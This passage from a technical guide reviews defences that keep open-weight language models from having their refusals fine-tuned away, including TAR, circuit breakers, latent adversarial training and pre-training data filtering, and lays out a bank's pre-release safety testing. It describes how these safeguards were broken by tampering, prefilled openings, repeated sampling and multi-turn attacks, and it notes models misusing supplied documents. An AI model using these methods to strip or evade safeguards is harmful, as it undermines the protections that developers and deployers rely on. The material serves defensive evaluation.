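1. In the inner loop, the software makes a copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. In the outer loop, it measures how unsafe the tampered copy has become and adjusts the original model so that the next tampered copy will be safer.

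Training minimises

*λ*₁ × average of *S*(tampered copy of *θ*) + *λ*₂ × *U*(*θ*)

*θ* stands for the original model's weights, and the average is over the simulated attacks. *S* is a loss that is high when a model is unsafe. *U* is a loss that is high when the original model has become less useful. It is the sum of the usual next-token loss on harmless text and the squared distance between the model's internal states and those it had before this training.

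Suppose a model fulfils 2% of harmful requests before the simulated attack and 80% after it. TAR trains the model to lower the 80% figure. Ordinary safety training targets only the 2%, so it has almost nothing left to correct.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the tampered copy would mean working back through every step of the attack, which may not be feasible. TAR takes a shortcut by working out which change would make the tampered copy safer and applying it to the original. If a weight is 2 in the original and 5 in the copy, and the copy would be safer with a slightly lower value, TAR slightly lowers the 2.

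The choice of *S* mattered a great deal. When the team rewarded high prediction error on dangerous text, the model learned to make the error enormous for the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding uncertainty, so that the tampered copy spread its predictions over many tokens, eventually blocked the simulated attacker throughout the attack. For refusals, the team used the DPO loss, which is low when the tampered copy still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

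Most of the experiments were about knowledge. The team trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to do badly on multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous expertise, where random guessing would get 25% right. They then tried to restore the model's accuracy with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks.

| Subject | Accuracy, undefended | With TAR, before attacks | With TAR, average after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, with TAR |
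|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The other methods in the comparison lost most of their effect. With the best of them, biosecurity accuracy rose back to 61.3%. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points on average, which few companies would accept in a product.

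TAR protected refusals only modestly, even in its developers' own tests. After tampering, the average harmful-response rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the score for conversational quality from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are meant to stop a model from producing a harmful answer even when its refusal training fails to make it refuse. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called representation rerouting, which trains an adapter to change the internal states that arise while the model processes harmful text, so that they no longer lead to a useful harmful answer. The model may then refuse or produce incoherent text.

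The method needs a set of harmful text and a retain set. The retain set contains ordinary conversations, legitimate requests that sound alarming and, for models that already refuse, examples of refusals. A model that refuses reliably rarely enters the harmful states, so the harmful set leaves out the requests and keeps only the harmful answers, which lets training act on what happens after a refusal has failed.

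The loss has two parts:

*a* × max(0, cosine similarity of new and original states on harmful text) + *b* × distance between new and original states on retained text

Suppose a harmful passage originally produces the state (3, 4). If the retrained model produces (4, 3), the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the first loss is high. If it produces (4, −3), the similarity and the loss are both 0. The maximum in the formula keeps the loss at 0 beyond a right angle, so turning the state further doesn't reduce it. During training, *a* falls and *b* rises, so the emphasis shifts from disrupting harmful states to preserving the rest.

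Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average rate of harmful responses across a range of attacks fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. When the tester supplied the start of a harmful answer, the rate fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, with almost no loss of conversational quality. This would suit the bank's drafting tool, which writes the opening of each reply.

None of those attacks changed the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a model with circuit breakers on harmful data, its harmful-response rate rose to 84.8%, higher than the ordinary model's 72.5%. A company should therefore treat circuit breakers as protection against harmful prompts, whether users type them or software inserts them. Even there, the first results may have been too favourable. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) made a few simple changes to one of the original tests, an attack on the numerical form of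 the input, and broke the defence every time.

### Latent adversarial training

TAR is expensive because every simulated attack is a small training run. Latent adversarial training simulates something cheaper, a disturbance to the model's internal states. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a version aimed at particular harmful behaviours. In its simplest form it alternates between two goals:

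- Choose a disturbance *δ*, within a size limit, that minimises −log *P*(harmful answer | request, *δ*).
- Adjust the weights to minimise −log *P*(refusal | request, *δ*).

Suppose a model refuses whenever its internal state scores above 3 along the refusal direction, and a harmful request scores 4.8. A disturbance of size 2 can push the score down to 2.8, and the model complies. To keep refusing under such disturbances, the model must either score these requests above 5 or depend less on that one direction.

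The team disturbed four evenly spaced layers of the network, and only at the request's tokens. The training data consisted of harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal, plus ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. The method took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training but ran on one GPU in under 12 hours.

Before further training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave harmful responses 48.8% of the time after a supplied opening. The rate was 13.5% after refusal training and 6.8% after latent adversarial training combined with a similar method that disturbs the model's input. Accuracy on general knowledge fell from 63.8% to 61.3%.

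Sheshadri and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly suppresses a harmful ability rather than removing it, so the ability can return. Disturbing the model's internal states during training is meant to expose what remains so that it can be trained against. In their experiments, models trained this way were slower to relearn knowledge that the team had tried to remove. The method also helped remove backdoors without the team knowing what triggered them. That could be useful to a company with a model of doubtful origin, but the team had at least a vague description of the behaviour it wanted to remove, and a company may have none.

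### What outside testing found

Each of these teams chose its own attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran the same tests on 21 open-weight models. Sixteen were ordinary releases with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training.

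The TamperBench benchmark covers nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, six fine-tune it with harmful intent, and one disturbs its internal states. For each pairing of a model with a kind of tampering, the team ran an automatic search of 40 trials with different settings, or 7,560 trials in all. It then kept the trial that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a test of general ability by more than 10%. The team set this limit because careless tampering can badly damage a model. Without it, one tampered version of Qwen3-8B answered harmful requests, but its score on the general test had fallen from 59% to 18%, so its answers might have been of little use.

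A judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 for whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, including the five with added defences. For each model, then, the search found at least one way to get detailed harmful answers while keeping most of the model's ability. Because the score also reflects quality, 0.74 doesn't mean that a model fulfilled 74% of requests.

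TAR did best of the five, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But even before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of its apparent resistance may just be reduced capability, because a less capable model gives less specific and less convincing answers even when it complies.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models, using each developer's recommended settings. Most made little difference against malicious tampering. Two defences badly damaged the Llama models and still left them harmful after an attack. Larger models don't seem to be safer. In a smaller search with one kind of tampering, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter models in the same families.

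The benchmark leaves out models whose developers removed dangerous knowledge before training.

### Why the developers' own tests looked better

Papers that propose defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or even tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues reviewed the field and found that the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers test them. An early version of the TAR paper reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps, but a later version refers to hundreds.

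Different units may explain part of the general gap. Casper and colleagues compare developers' claims, given in thousands of training *examples*, with outside tests, given in hundreds of training *steps*. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples are only about 310 steps. But TAR's early claim was already in steps, so units can't explain that case.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, looked for better explanations by retesting TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise. They used the developers' released models and mostly stayed within the kinds of attack the developers said their defences could resist.

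One reason was luck. The original code fed in the training data in a fixed order, so repeating an attack gave the same result each time. The team shuffled the data and ran each of three attacks on TAR five times. The best run of each attack restored accuracy on the biosecurity questions to more than 60%. TAR's developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third partly succeeded. Their figures were within the range of the new runs, so they weren't wrong, but an attacker can keep trying until a run succeeds.

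The developers had also tried too few variations of the attacks. Small changes to the training software or its settings made some attacks much more reliable. TAR's protection seemed to depend partly on making the first steps of an attack unstable, and an attacker who understands this can avoid the instability. Training against simulated attacks generally has this weakness because the developer has to choose the attacks in advance, while the attacker can study the finished model.

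TAR's developers reported a mean over 28 attacks, which hid the failures. Most of the attacks were similar, and the only two that used a particular common form of fine-tuning broke the defence. If, for example, 26 attacks leave accuracy at 30% and two restore it to 65%, the average is 32.5%. The defence then appears to work, but an attacker needs only one of the two successful attacks.

The results also depended on how testers asked the questions. An early TAR model scored no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions when testers looked only at the answer letter it ranked highest. When they put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it got more than 45% right, so the knowledge was still there.

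Qi and colleagues suggest that developers make narrower claims, as the makers of safes do. One rating certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A vendor of a "tamper-resistant" model should likewise state which kinds of change it tested, how many times it repeated each test and the worst result. The tests should cover more than fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that defences against retraining leave harmful knowledge in the model, and that simpler methods can bring it out, though TAR generally held up better than the undefended model.

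### Whether partial resistance is worth having

One reply to these results is that a defence doesn't have to be unbreakable, because some people will give up if tampering is slower and more expensive. *TamperTest*, a testing framework presented in 2026, applies this idea by tracking a model's safety and ability throughout an attack. A before-and-after test would give the same result for a defence that failed at once and one that failed near the end.

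But the starting cost is very low. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and a tenfold increase on $20 is only $200. With a public model, only one person has to pay, and they can then share the stripped copy with everyone else. The reply is stronger for the bank's 40 lenders, because their model isn't public. Each would have to do the work itself, and a bored employee might not bother.

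Another reply is that accidents are easier to prevent than attacks. A lender that fine-tunes the assistant on its own letters isn't looking for the settings that do the most damage. Tamper-resistant training could protect the lender even if it didn't stop an expert attacker, and Qi and colleagues agree that this would be progress.

The evidence that these defences protect against accidental damage is mixed. In TamperBench, one model defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, had an average harmfulness score of 0.26 after fine-tuning on harmless data, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. It did no better than the undefended model against malicious tampering, so CRL seems to protect only against accidents here. Hossain and colleagues also tuned two defences against a weaker attack, a short run with only a small share of harmful data. One of them, Booster, cut the harmfulness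 score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. However, Qi and colleagues largely undid RepNoise with 100 harmless examples, although those examples came from an earlier search for harmless data that damages safety.

The bank could reasonably try such a defence before giving the assistant to the lenders, provided the assistant still writes good letters afterwards. The bank should test the defence by fine-tuning the assistant on letters like the ones the lenders write.

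### A model that cannot answer

All these defences start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Training then makes the model refuse to provide it, or temporarily removes its ability to do so. If a model never learned the material, an attacker has to teach it.

Qi and colleagues propose a test for whether a model has really lost some knowledge. If it has, fine-tuning it on unrelated data shouldn't bring that knowledge back. TAR failed this test, because the model recovered most of its accuracy on the biosecurity questions after fine-tuning on material that contained none of the supposedly removed knowledge.

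O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to produce a model that passes by filtering its pre-training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their filter works in two stages:

1. A program looks for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training data, and more than 90% do.
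2. A small classifier reads the rest and decides which to remove.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model, but the team often left it out. For the main part of the filtered models' pre-training, they removed every document that the word list had caught, about 8.4% of the total, including some harmless biology. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what the defences added after training could resist. Fine-tuning them on unrelated encyclopaedia articles didn't improve their biothreat knowledge at all. The same harmless training quickly disabled the circuit breakers that suppressed this knowledge in an unfiltered model.

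Even so, 10,000 steps took the team only about 17 hours on two GPUs. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, puts the cost at about $200 and notes that nobody has rigorously studied how resistance changes with model size. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands, but they think the real obstacle is getting the data. Building the research dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. This obstacle hardly exists for refusals. The model can already comply with harmful requests, so a few harmful examples are enough to remove its refusals.

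The UK AI Security Institute, some of whose staff worked on the study, ranks curating training data and auditing with full access to the weights as the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models.

### What filtering leaves open

A filtered model can still use information that the user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When given the relevant abstract, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breakers made the models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

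Many business systems constantly supply their models with text. The bank's assistant, for example, reads letters in which customers explain exactly how a fraud worked. Even a model trained without any text about fraud could turn such a letter into instructions. Such a model might be worse at finding the right documents, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for conduct, because a model needs no specialised facts to be rude or willing to help with a crime. When other teams filtered toxic or generally harmful text out of pre-training data, the models were sometimes easier to mislead, perhaps because they had seen less of what they were supposed to avoid. Filtering therefore can't teach a model to refuse a request for a fake invoice, and removing everything about invoices and fraud would make the model useless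 to the bank.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering a whole scientific field out of training data gives more durable protection than filtering out a narrow topic within one. It is unclear whether filtering can work where harmful and useful knowledge overlap heavily, as in cybersecurity. In one test, filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to tell why.

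The evidence in *Deep Ignorance* comes from small models that had no chat training and answered multiple-choice questions. Such questions can mislead, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public version of the biosecurity test. *Deep Ignorance* therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. It also tested the models without options, and the filtered ones did no better than chance.

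Few companies can use filtering themselves, because it has to happen before the model is trained. A buyer can ask which subjects the developer filtered and whether the model still lacked that knowledge after fine-tuning. For a chemicals manufacturer or a laboratory, the answers could determine which model to choose. Such a company could even benefit from filtering's main weakness if it hosts a filtered model itself, because it can then connect the model to specialist documents for approved staff only.

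The bank would gain little from this, since the harms on its list are mostly matters of conduct. If it worries that the 40 lenders might remove the assistant's refusals, it would do better to host the model for them than to give them the weights.

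## Testing the adapted system before release

The bank now wants to use the model it downloaded, fine-tuned on 20,000 letters, merged with its adapter and compressed to 4 bits. Only a test of this final version can show whether it still refuses what it should. The test should also show whether any weakness came with the download or from the bank's own changes, and whether the filters are masking it.

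### The procedure

1. Freeze the version.
2. Run the downloaded model and the adapted one on the same harmful requests, each with its lawful twin.
3. Repeat with other wordings, languages and conversation lengths, and with the opening of the reply supplied.
4. Repeat with the real system prompt, documents and tools.
5. Do all of this with the filters off, then on.
6. Fine-tune a copy of the adapted model on harmless data and test the copy.
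7. Have people check the judge model's verdicts before anyone compares the results with the limits.

Freezing the version means recording a fingerprint of the weights file, together with the system prompt, documents, tools, sampling settings and judge instructions, and changing none of them until the test is over. Settings that look minor can matter. In tests by Scale AI, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning detected that a fact was missing in 86% of cases with thinking on, but in only 37% with it off. If the bank tested its summaries in one mode and served them in the other, it would know little about the summaries its staff receive. Repeating the same training also produces a new version. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* shows that models trained with the same recipe can fail on different requests.

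The downloaded model should get the same system prompt and settings as the adapted one. Otherwise the comparison measures the effect of the prompt as well as the training. If the adapted model does worse, the bank can test the copies it saved before merging and before compression to see which step caused the decline. An internal refusal score can help the bank decide which of several versions to test first.

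The bank should score each pair of requests as a whole, as well as scoring the harmful and lawful requests separately, because averages can hide a model that reacts only to topics. Suppose the model answers both requests in every pair about refunds and declines both in every pair about invoices. With equal numbers of each, it gets half the harmful requests and half the lawful ones right. Those scores suggest mediocre judgement, but the model hasn't distinguished the harmful request from the lawful one in any pair.

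Variants of one request aren't independent evidence. If the bank writes 150 requests and puts each into ten forms, it still has 150 requests. The cautious way to count is to record a request as failed if any form of it fails, and also report the results for each form separately.

The bank should also send each request several times, because the software picks tokens partly at random. A model that complies one time in ten passes a one-attempt test 90% of the time, but over five attempts it complies at least once 41% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks against three open-weight models and found that repeated sampling can produce unsafe answers after an initial refusal. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks, so both of the bank's models must get the same number of attempts.

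Testing with the filters off measures the model itself, while testing with them on measures what staff will encounter, including lawful letters that a filter blocks. If 15 harmful answers appear with the filters off and one gets through with them on, the filter is useful but the model's safety has weakened. The bank should record both results, because an internal job that bypasses the filter will get all 15 harmful answers.

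The fine-tuned copy is used to test how the next quarterly retraining might affect the system, so ideally the bank trains it on letters not yet used in training. TamperBench likewise includes harmless fine-tuning to simulate accidental damage. The bank needs more than one copy because Paramkusham's otherwise identical runs gave very different harmful-response rates. If the copies stop refusing harmful requests, the present version may still be fit for use, but the bank shouldn't assume that its current training recipe will preserve refusals next quarter.

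### What the public tests measure

Public tests help the bank compare candidate models and find weaknesses it hadn't thought of, and a collection such as Model Risk Bench saves some of the work of assembling them. Most of these tests send the model a single short request with nothing attached.

Two newer tests add retrieved documents. Answering from such documents is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) uses harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and varies what the model gets to read. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2025) introduces RAGRefuse, which combines harmless and harmful questions with documents containing different amounts of harmful text.

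| Test | What it measures | What the bank would miss |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | Whether an answer complies with a harmful request, and how specific and convincing it is, from 0 to 1 | Over-refusal, and how many answers were fully harmful |
| XSTest | Refusals of 250 legitimate requests that sound alarming | Long letters from distressed customers |
| FORTRESS | Risk on 500 dangerous prompts about national security and public safety; refusals of 500 harmless look-alikes | Profiling, leaks of customer data and instructions planted in letters |
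| RAG-Safety-Bench | Harmful questions under four document conditions | Privacy, requests to write harmful material, and languages other than English |
| RAGRefuse | Refusals when retrieved text is partly harmful, in medical, chemical and open domains | Banking |

Simply counting non-refusals as successful attacks includes answers that contain little of use. StrongREJECT's scale corrects this older fault, but an average on the scale is still hard to compare with a limit like the bank's. An average of 0.05 over 100 requests could come from five complete harmful answers or from a little help in all 100.

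Different safety tests also agree only partly, so a model can get noticeably worse on one and not on another. When Hossain and colleagues tampered with models, increases in StrongREJECT scores had correlations of 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests.

RAG-Safety-Bench doesn't cover privacy, because its documents are public, or writing tasks, because it contains only questions. Both are among the bank's main concerns, so the bank's own test requests have to cover them.

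### Documents, tools and long conversations

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, with and without five retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Harmful documents explain only part of the rise. For 94.7% of the questions, the retrieved paragraphs contained no harmful answer, and the model still answered 7.9% of those unsafely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% with safe documents.

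An and colleagues read examples and found that models used harmless material for harmful purposes. One model used a document about countering climate change denial to write a misleading speech in favour of denial. Models also added facts that weren't in the documents, despite being told to use only the documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources doesn't resemble the requests in safety training, so the refusals learned there don't carry over.

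Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated the possible causes. They asked five models 346 harmful questions under four conditions and recorded how often the models gave the correct answer:

| Model | No documents | Documents contain the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
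| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Judge models rated fewer of these answers harmful, partly because some only described historical events, but harmful answers were also most common when the documents contained the requested information. The models were safest with unrelated documents, so length alone doesn't weaken refusals. With documents on the same topic, the rate of harmful answers mostly stayed close to the rate without documents. Qwen was the main exception, and in one case it wrote that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from memory.

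This is milder than what An and colleagues found with safe documents. The two teams used different models and judges, and An and colleagues relied on automatic judges to decide which documents were safe, so some of their "safe" documents may have contained part of an answer. For the bank, this disagreement matters less than the column for documents that contain the answer, which both teams would accept. The bank's assistant reads letters in which victims explain how a fraud worked, so its documents often contain the answer.

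The column for unrelated documents shows how a test can mistake missing information for a safety refusal. Many of those models declined because they couldn't find the answer in the documents they were given, and that reason disappears when a letter contains the answer. The bank should therefore test with letters that contain the harmful details, and count "the documents don't mention this" separately from a refusal on grounds of harm.

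Maskey and colleagues found that harmful passages in retrieved text can also make models refuse harmless questions, and that the effect varies with the model, the subject and the density of the harmful text. A request to summarize a scam letter, for example, is harmless even though the letter is not. The test should therefore include each of the bank's letters twice, once with a harmful request and once with a lawful one.

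There is less evidence about tools. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) gave five models the ability to search for information and found that they refused less often, in some cases no more often than versions whose refusals had been removed. Adding safety instructions to the prompt only partly reversed this. A tool that sends email or moves money can do more harm than search. If the bank adds such a tool, it should test with dummy accounts and check what the model did, because a judge that reads only the reply would pass a model that wrote "I can't do that" but made the transfer anyway.

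Long conversations seem to weaken refusals too, though the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), Cisco tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded 2 to 10 times as often as single-message attacks. The multi-message attacks succeeded 26% of the time against the most resistant model and 93% of the time against the least resistant. Cisco sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial interest in these results.

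Part of the gap may come from the extra attempts that a longer conversation allows. If each message independently had a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, ten messages would produce at least one about 40% of the time, even if the conversation did not weaken the model's safeguards. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a much smaller study, 4 of 15 conversations produced a harmful answer, 3 of them in the first round. To separate the effect of extra attempts from that of the conversation itself, the bank can compare one ten-message conversation with ten attempts at the same request, each in a new conversation.

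### What the bank's counts show

The bank begins with a trial of 500 harmful requests, 100 from each of its five groups of harms, and keeps at least 750 others back for the final test. The judge finds 3 harmful answers from the downloaded model and 15 from the adapted one:

| | Adapted model safe | Adapted model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Downloaded model safe** | 483 | 14 |
| **Downloaded model fails** | 2 | 1 |

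The harmful-response rate has risen from 0.6% to 3.0%. To see whether chance could explain this, the bank can ignore the 484 requests on which the two models did equally well or badly. That leaves 16, of which 14 are new failures and 2 are repairs. If adaptation had made no difference, each of the 16 would be as likely to be a repair as a new failure, like the toss of a coin. The chance of two or fewer repairs would be

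(1 + 16 + 120) / 2¹⁶ = 137 / 65,536 ≈ 0.002

Doubling this, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives a *p*-value of about 0.004, so chance is a poor explanation. This is the exact McNemar test. It requires the results for each request, so a supplier's two percentages aren't enough.

The *p*-value shows only that something changed, but the bank's rule limits the rise to one percentage point. The observed rise is 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 4.0. The adapted model has probably broken the rule, and the test certainly doesn't show that it complies.

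A result that isn't statistically significant would not be a pass either. With four new failures and no repairs, the true rate of new failures could be as high as 1.8%, even though the *p*-value would be 0.125, which many people would read as no change.

The bank should also check which groups the failures are in. If nine of the 15 are in the fraud group, that group's failure rate is 9%, against a limit of 2%.

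### What a clean result would leave open

Suppose a later version fulfils none of 300 harmful requests. By the 3/*n* rule, its true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Meeting the bank's 2% limit takes 150 requests in a group with no failures, about 240 with one failure and about 310 with two. The bank has to fix the size of the test in advance, since adding requests until the results meet the limit would undermine the calculation.

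These bounds apply to requests like the ones in the test, arriving in similar proportions. They are reasonable for accidental failures, when staff make ordinary requests, but they don't cover an adversary who searches for requests that make the model fail.

Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets a harmful answer. A test of 300 random wordings has a 74% chance of finding none of these. If it finds none, the bank would correctly conclude that the rate is below 1%. But a person who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and software that tries 5,000 will almost certainly find one. In practice the search is quicker, because an attacker can learn from each failed attempt. Anyone who finds a wording that works can also share it with others.

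The bank also needs skilled people to search separately for failures, with the same access as staff, because a larger random sample doesn't solve this problem. The bank should report what they found and how much effort it took, for example that two people found one failure in five days. A success rate from such a search is less useful because it is a poor guide to how the system performs in ordinary use.

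### When the judge is wrong

The bank's figures so far take the judge model's verdicts as correct. Suppose people have checked the judge and found that it catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. A standard correction, first used for imperfect medical tests, then gives

true rate = (flagged rate − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

For the adapted model, the estimated rate of harmful answers is (0.03 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1.1%. By this estimate, about 6 of the 500 answers are harmful, and the judge caught 5 of them and wrongly flagged 10 others.

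The corrected rate does not show that the adapted model passes, because the same correction gives the downloaded model a harmful-response rate of −1.6%, which is impossible. A judge that flags 2% of safe answers should have flagged about ten of the downloaded model's, but it flagged three. The judge probably makes fewer mistakes on the downloaded model's answers than on the adapted model's. Plain refusals are easy to judge, while answers written in the style of the bank's staff may be harder.

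*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction for judge error to two models can rank the wrong one higher if the judge isn't equally accurate on both. In a test on biology questions (not safety), the corrected figures indicated with high confidence that the less accurate model was better.

The 1.1% is also less precise than it looks. If the 2% came from 4 false flags among 200 safe answers, the judge's real false-flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, and the corrected rate could be from zero to nearly 3%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes confidence intervals that include this second source of uncertainty.

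The bank has only 18 flagged answers, so two people who don't know which model wrote each one can check them all. They can also check a random sample of the unflagged answers for harm the judge missed. The formula is more useful to a developer with 50,000 answers.

Research on judges suggests that this reading is worth the time. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human labels on 596 answers, of which a little under half were harmful:

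| Judge | Share of its flags that people agreed with | Share of harmful answers it caught |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier, trained for this task | 83.5% | 97.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a short rubric | 81.0% | 64.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with a short rubric | 94.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with a short rubric | 88.9% | 5.9% |

The last of these would rate a model as almost perfectly safe even if it gave harmful answers 15% of the time. The three general models are small and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so a stronger judge should do better, but a company might well choose a small model to save money.

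The specialised classifier errs in the opposite direction and, by these figures, wrongly flagged about one in six harmless answers. Gao suggests multiplying a reported rate by the share of flags that people agree with, here 83.5%. This works only if harmful answers are about as common as they were in the set used to check the judge. Nearly all answers in the bank's test are safe, so false flags would make up a much larger share of all flags.

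A judge can also miss harmful answers on one subject. Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three safety classifiers over the same answers. On questions about fraud and scams, LlamaGuard flagged 14.8% of answers and WildGuard 16.2%, but ShieldGemma flagged 0.2%. They had ShieldGemma check for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, none of which covers fraud well. A bank that tested its system only with ShieldGemma, using those four categories, would conclude that the system had no problem with fraud.

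Searching for refusal phrases is even worse, particularly outside English. When Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages, the average attack success rate was 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% according to a judge following StrongREJECT's instructions. Presumably most of the replies were unhelpful but contained none of the expected phrases.

Judges do worst on answers to deliberate attacks. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a judge flagged 54.9% of answers to adversarial requests, while people flagged 29.7%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges performed little better than chance against 6,642 human labels. The team labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged, which excluded the easy refusals that judges usually get right. A flagged answer is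 therefore weak evidence until somebody reads it, but the result doesn't mean that half the verdicts in an ordinary refusal test are wrong.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which four judges agreed almost unanimously and were mostly wrong. Judges also disagree partly because they define success differently, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out in its comparison of six common evaluators. Before anyone labels responses, the bank therefore has to write down whether half an answer with a warning attached counts as harmful.

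### What to ask a supplier

A supplier's results can save the bank some testing, if they come with enough detail. The bank should ask:

- Which exact file did you test, and with what system prompt, filters and settings?
- How many harmful and lawful requests did you use, and how many failed in each group?
- Which judge did you use, and how often did people agree with it on answers like these?
- What were the results with filters off, with supplied openings, in other languages and with documents and tools?
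- How did refusals change after harmless fine-tuning, merging and compression, and over how many runs?
- Did you fine-tune the model with harmful intent before release? What was the worst result, and who outside the company checked the method?
- Did you train on these tests, or on requests like them?

Few suppliers will be able to answer all of these. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found large differences in developers' safety practices and no common standard for deciding when to release a model openly. Of the technical reports Cisco read in 2025, those from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps against malicious fine-tuning, while those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't discuss safety or security.

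Test results for deliberately harmful fine-tuning are especially scarce. In August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, that had been tested this way before release. The models they discuss date from 2025, so a newer one may also have been tested.

The gpt-oss tests are a good example of what to ask for, but also show that such tests can be limited in scope. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) explains that refusal tests cover only the released version of a model, which an attacker can retrain. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as possible in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" capability level in either. METR (2025), an independent evaluator, reviewed the method but did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI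 should release it.

These tests measured how much serious harm a model stripped of its safeguards could do. They don't show whether gpt-oss would still refuse to write a fake invoice after a bank had trained it on complaint letters. No supplier can test this for the bank, because suppliers don't have the letters.

### Deciding on release

The version in the trial should not go into use. Reading the flagged answers might reduce the 15 failures, but unless it removes most of them the bank should go back to an earlier checkpoint or add protection during training. It then runs the final test on the requests it kept back, and releases the new version only if:

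- the fingerprint of the tested file matches the file on the servers;
- with filters off, each group of harms has no failures in 150 requests, or no more than one in 240 or two in 310 if the bank chose a larger test;
- there are at most two new failures among 750 requests overall;
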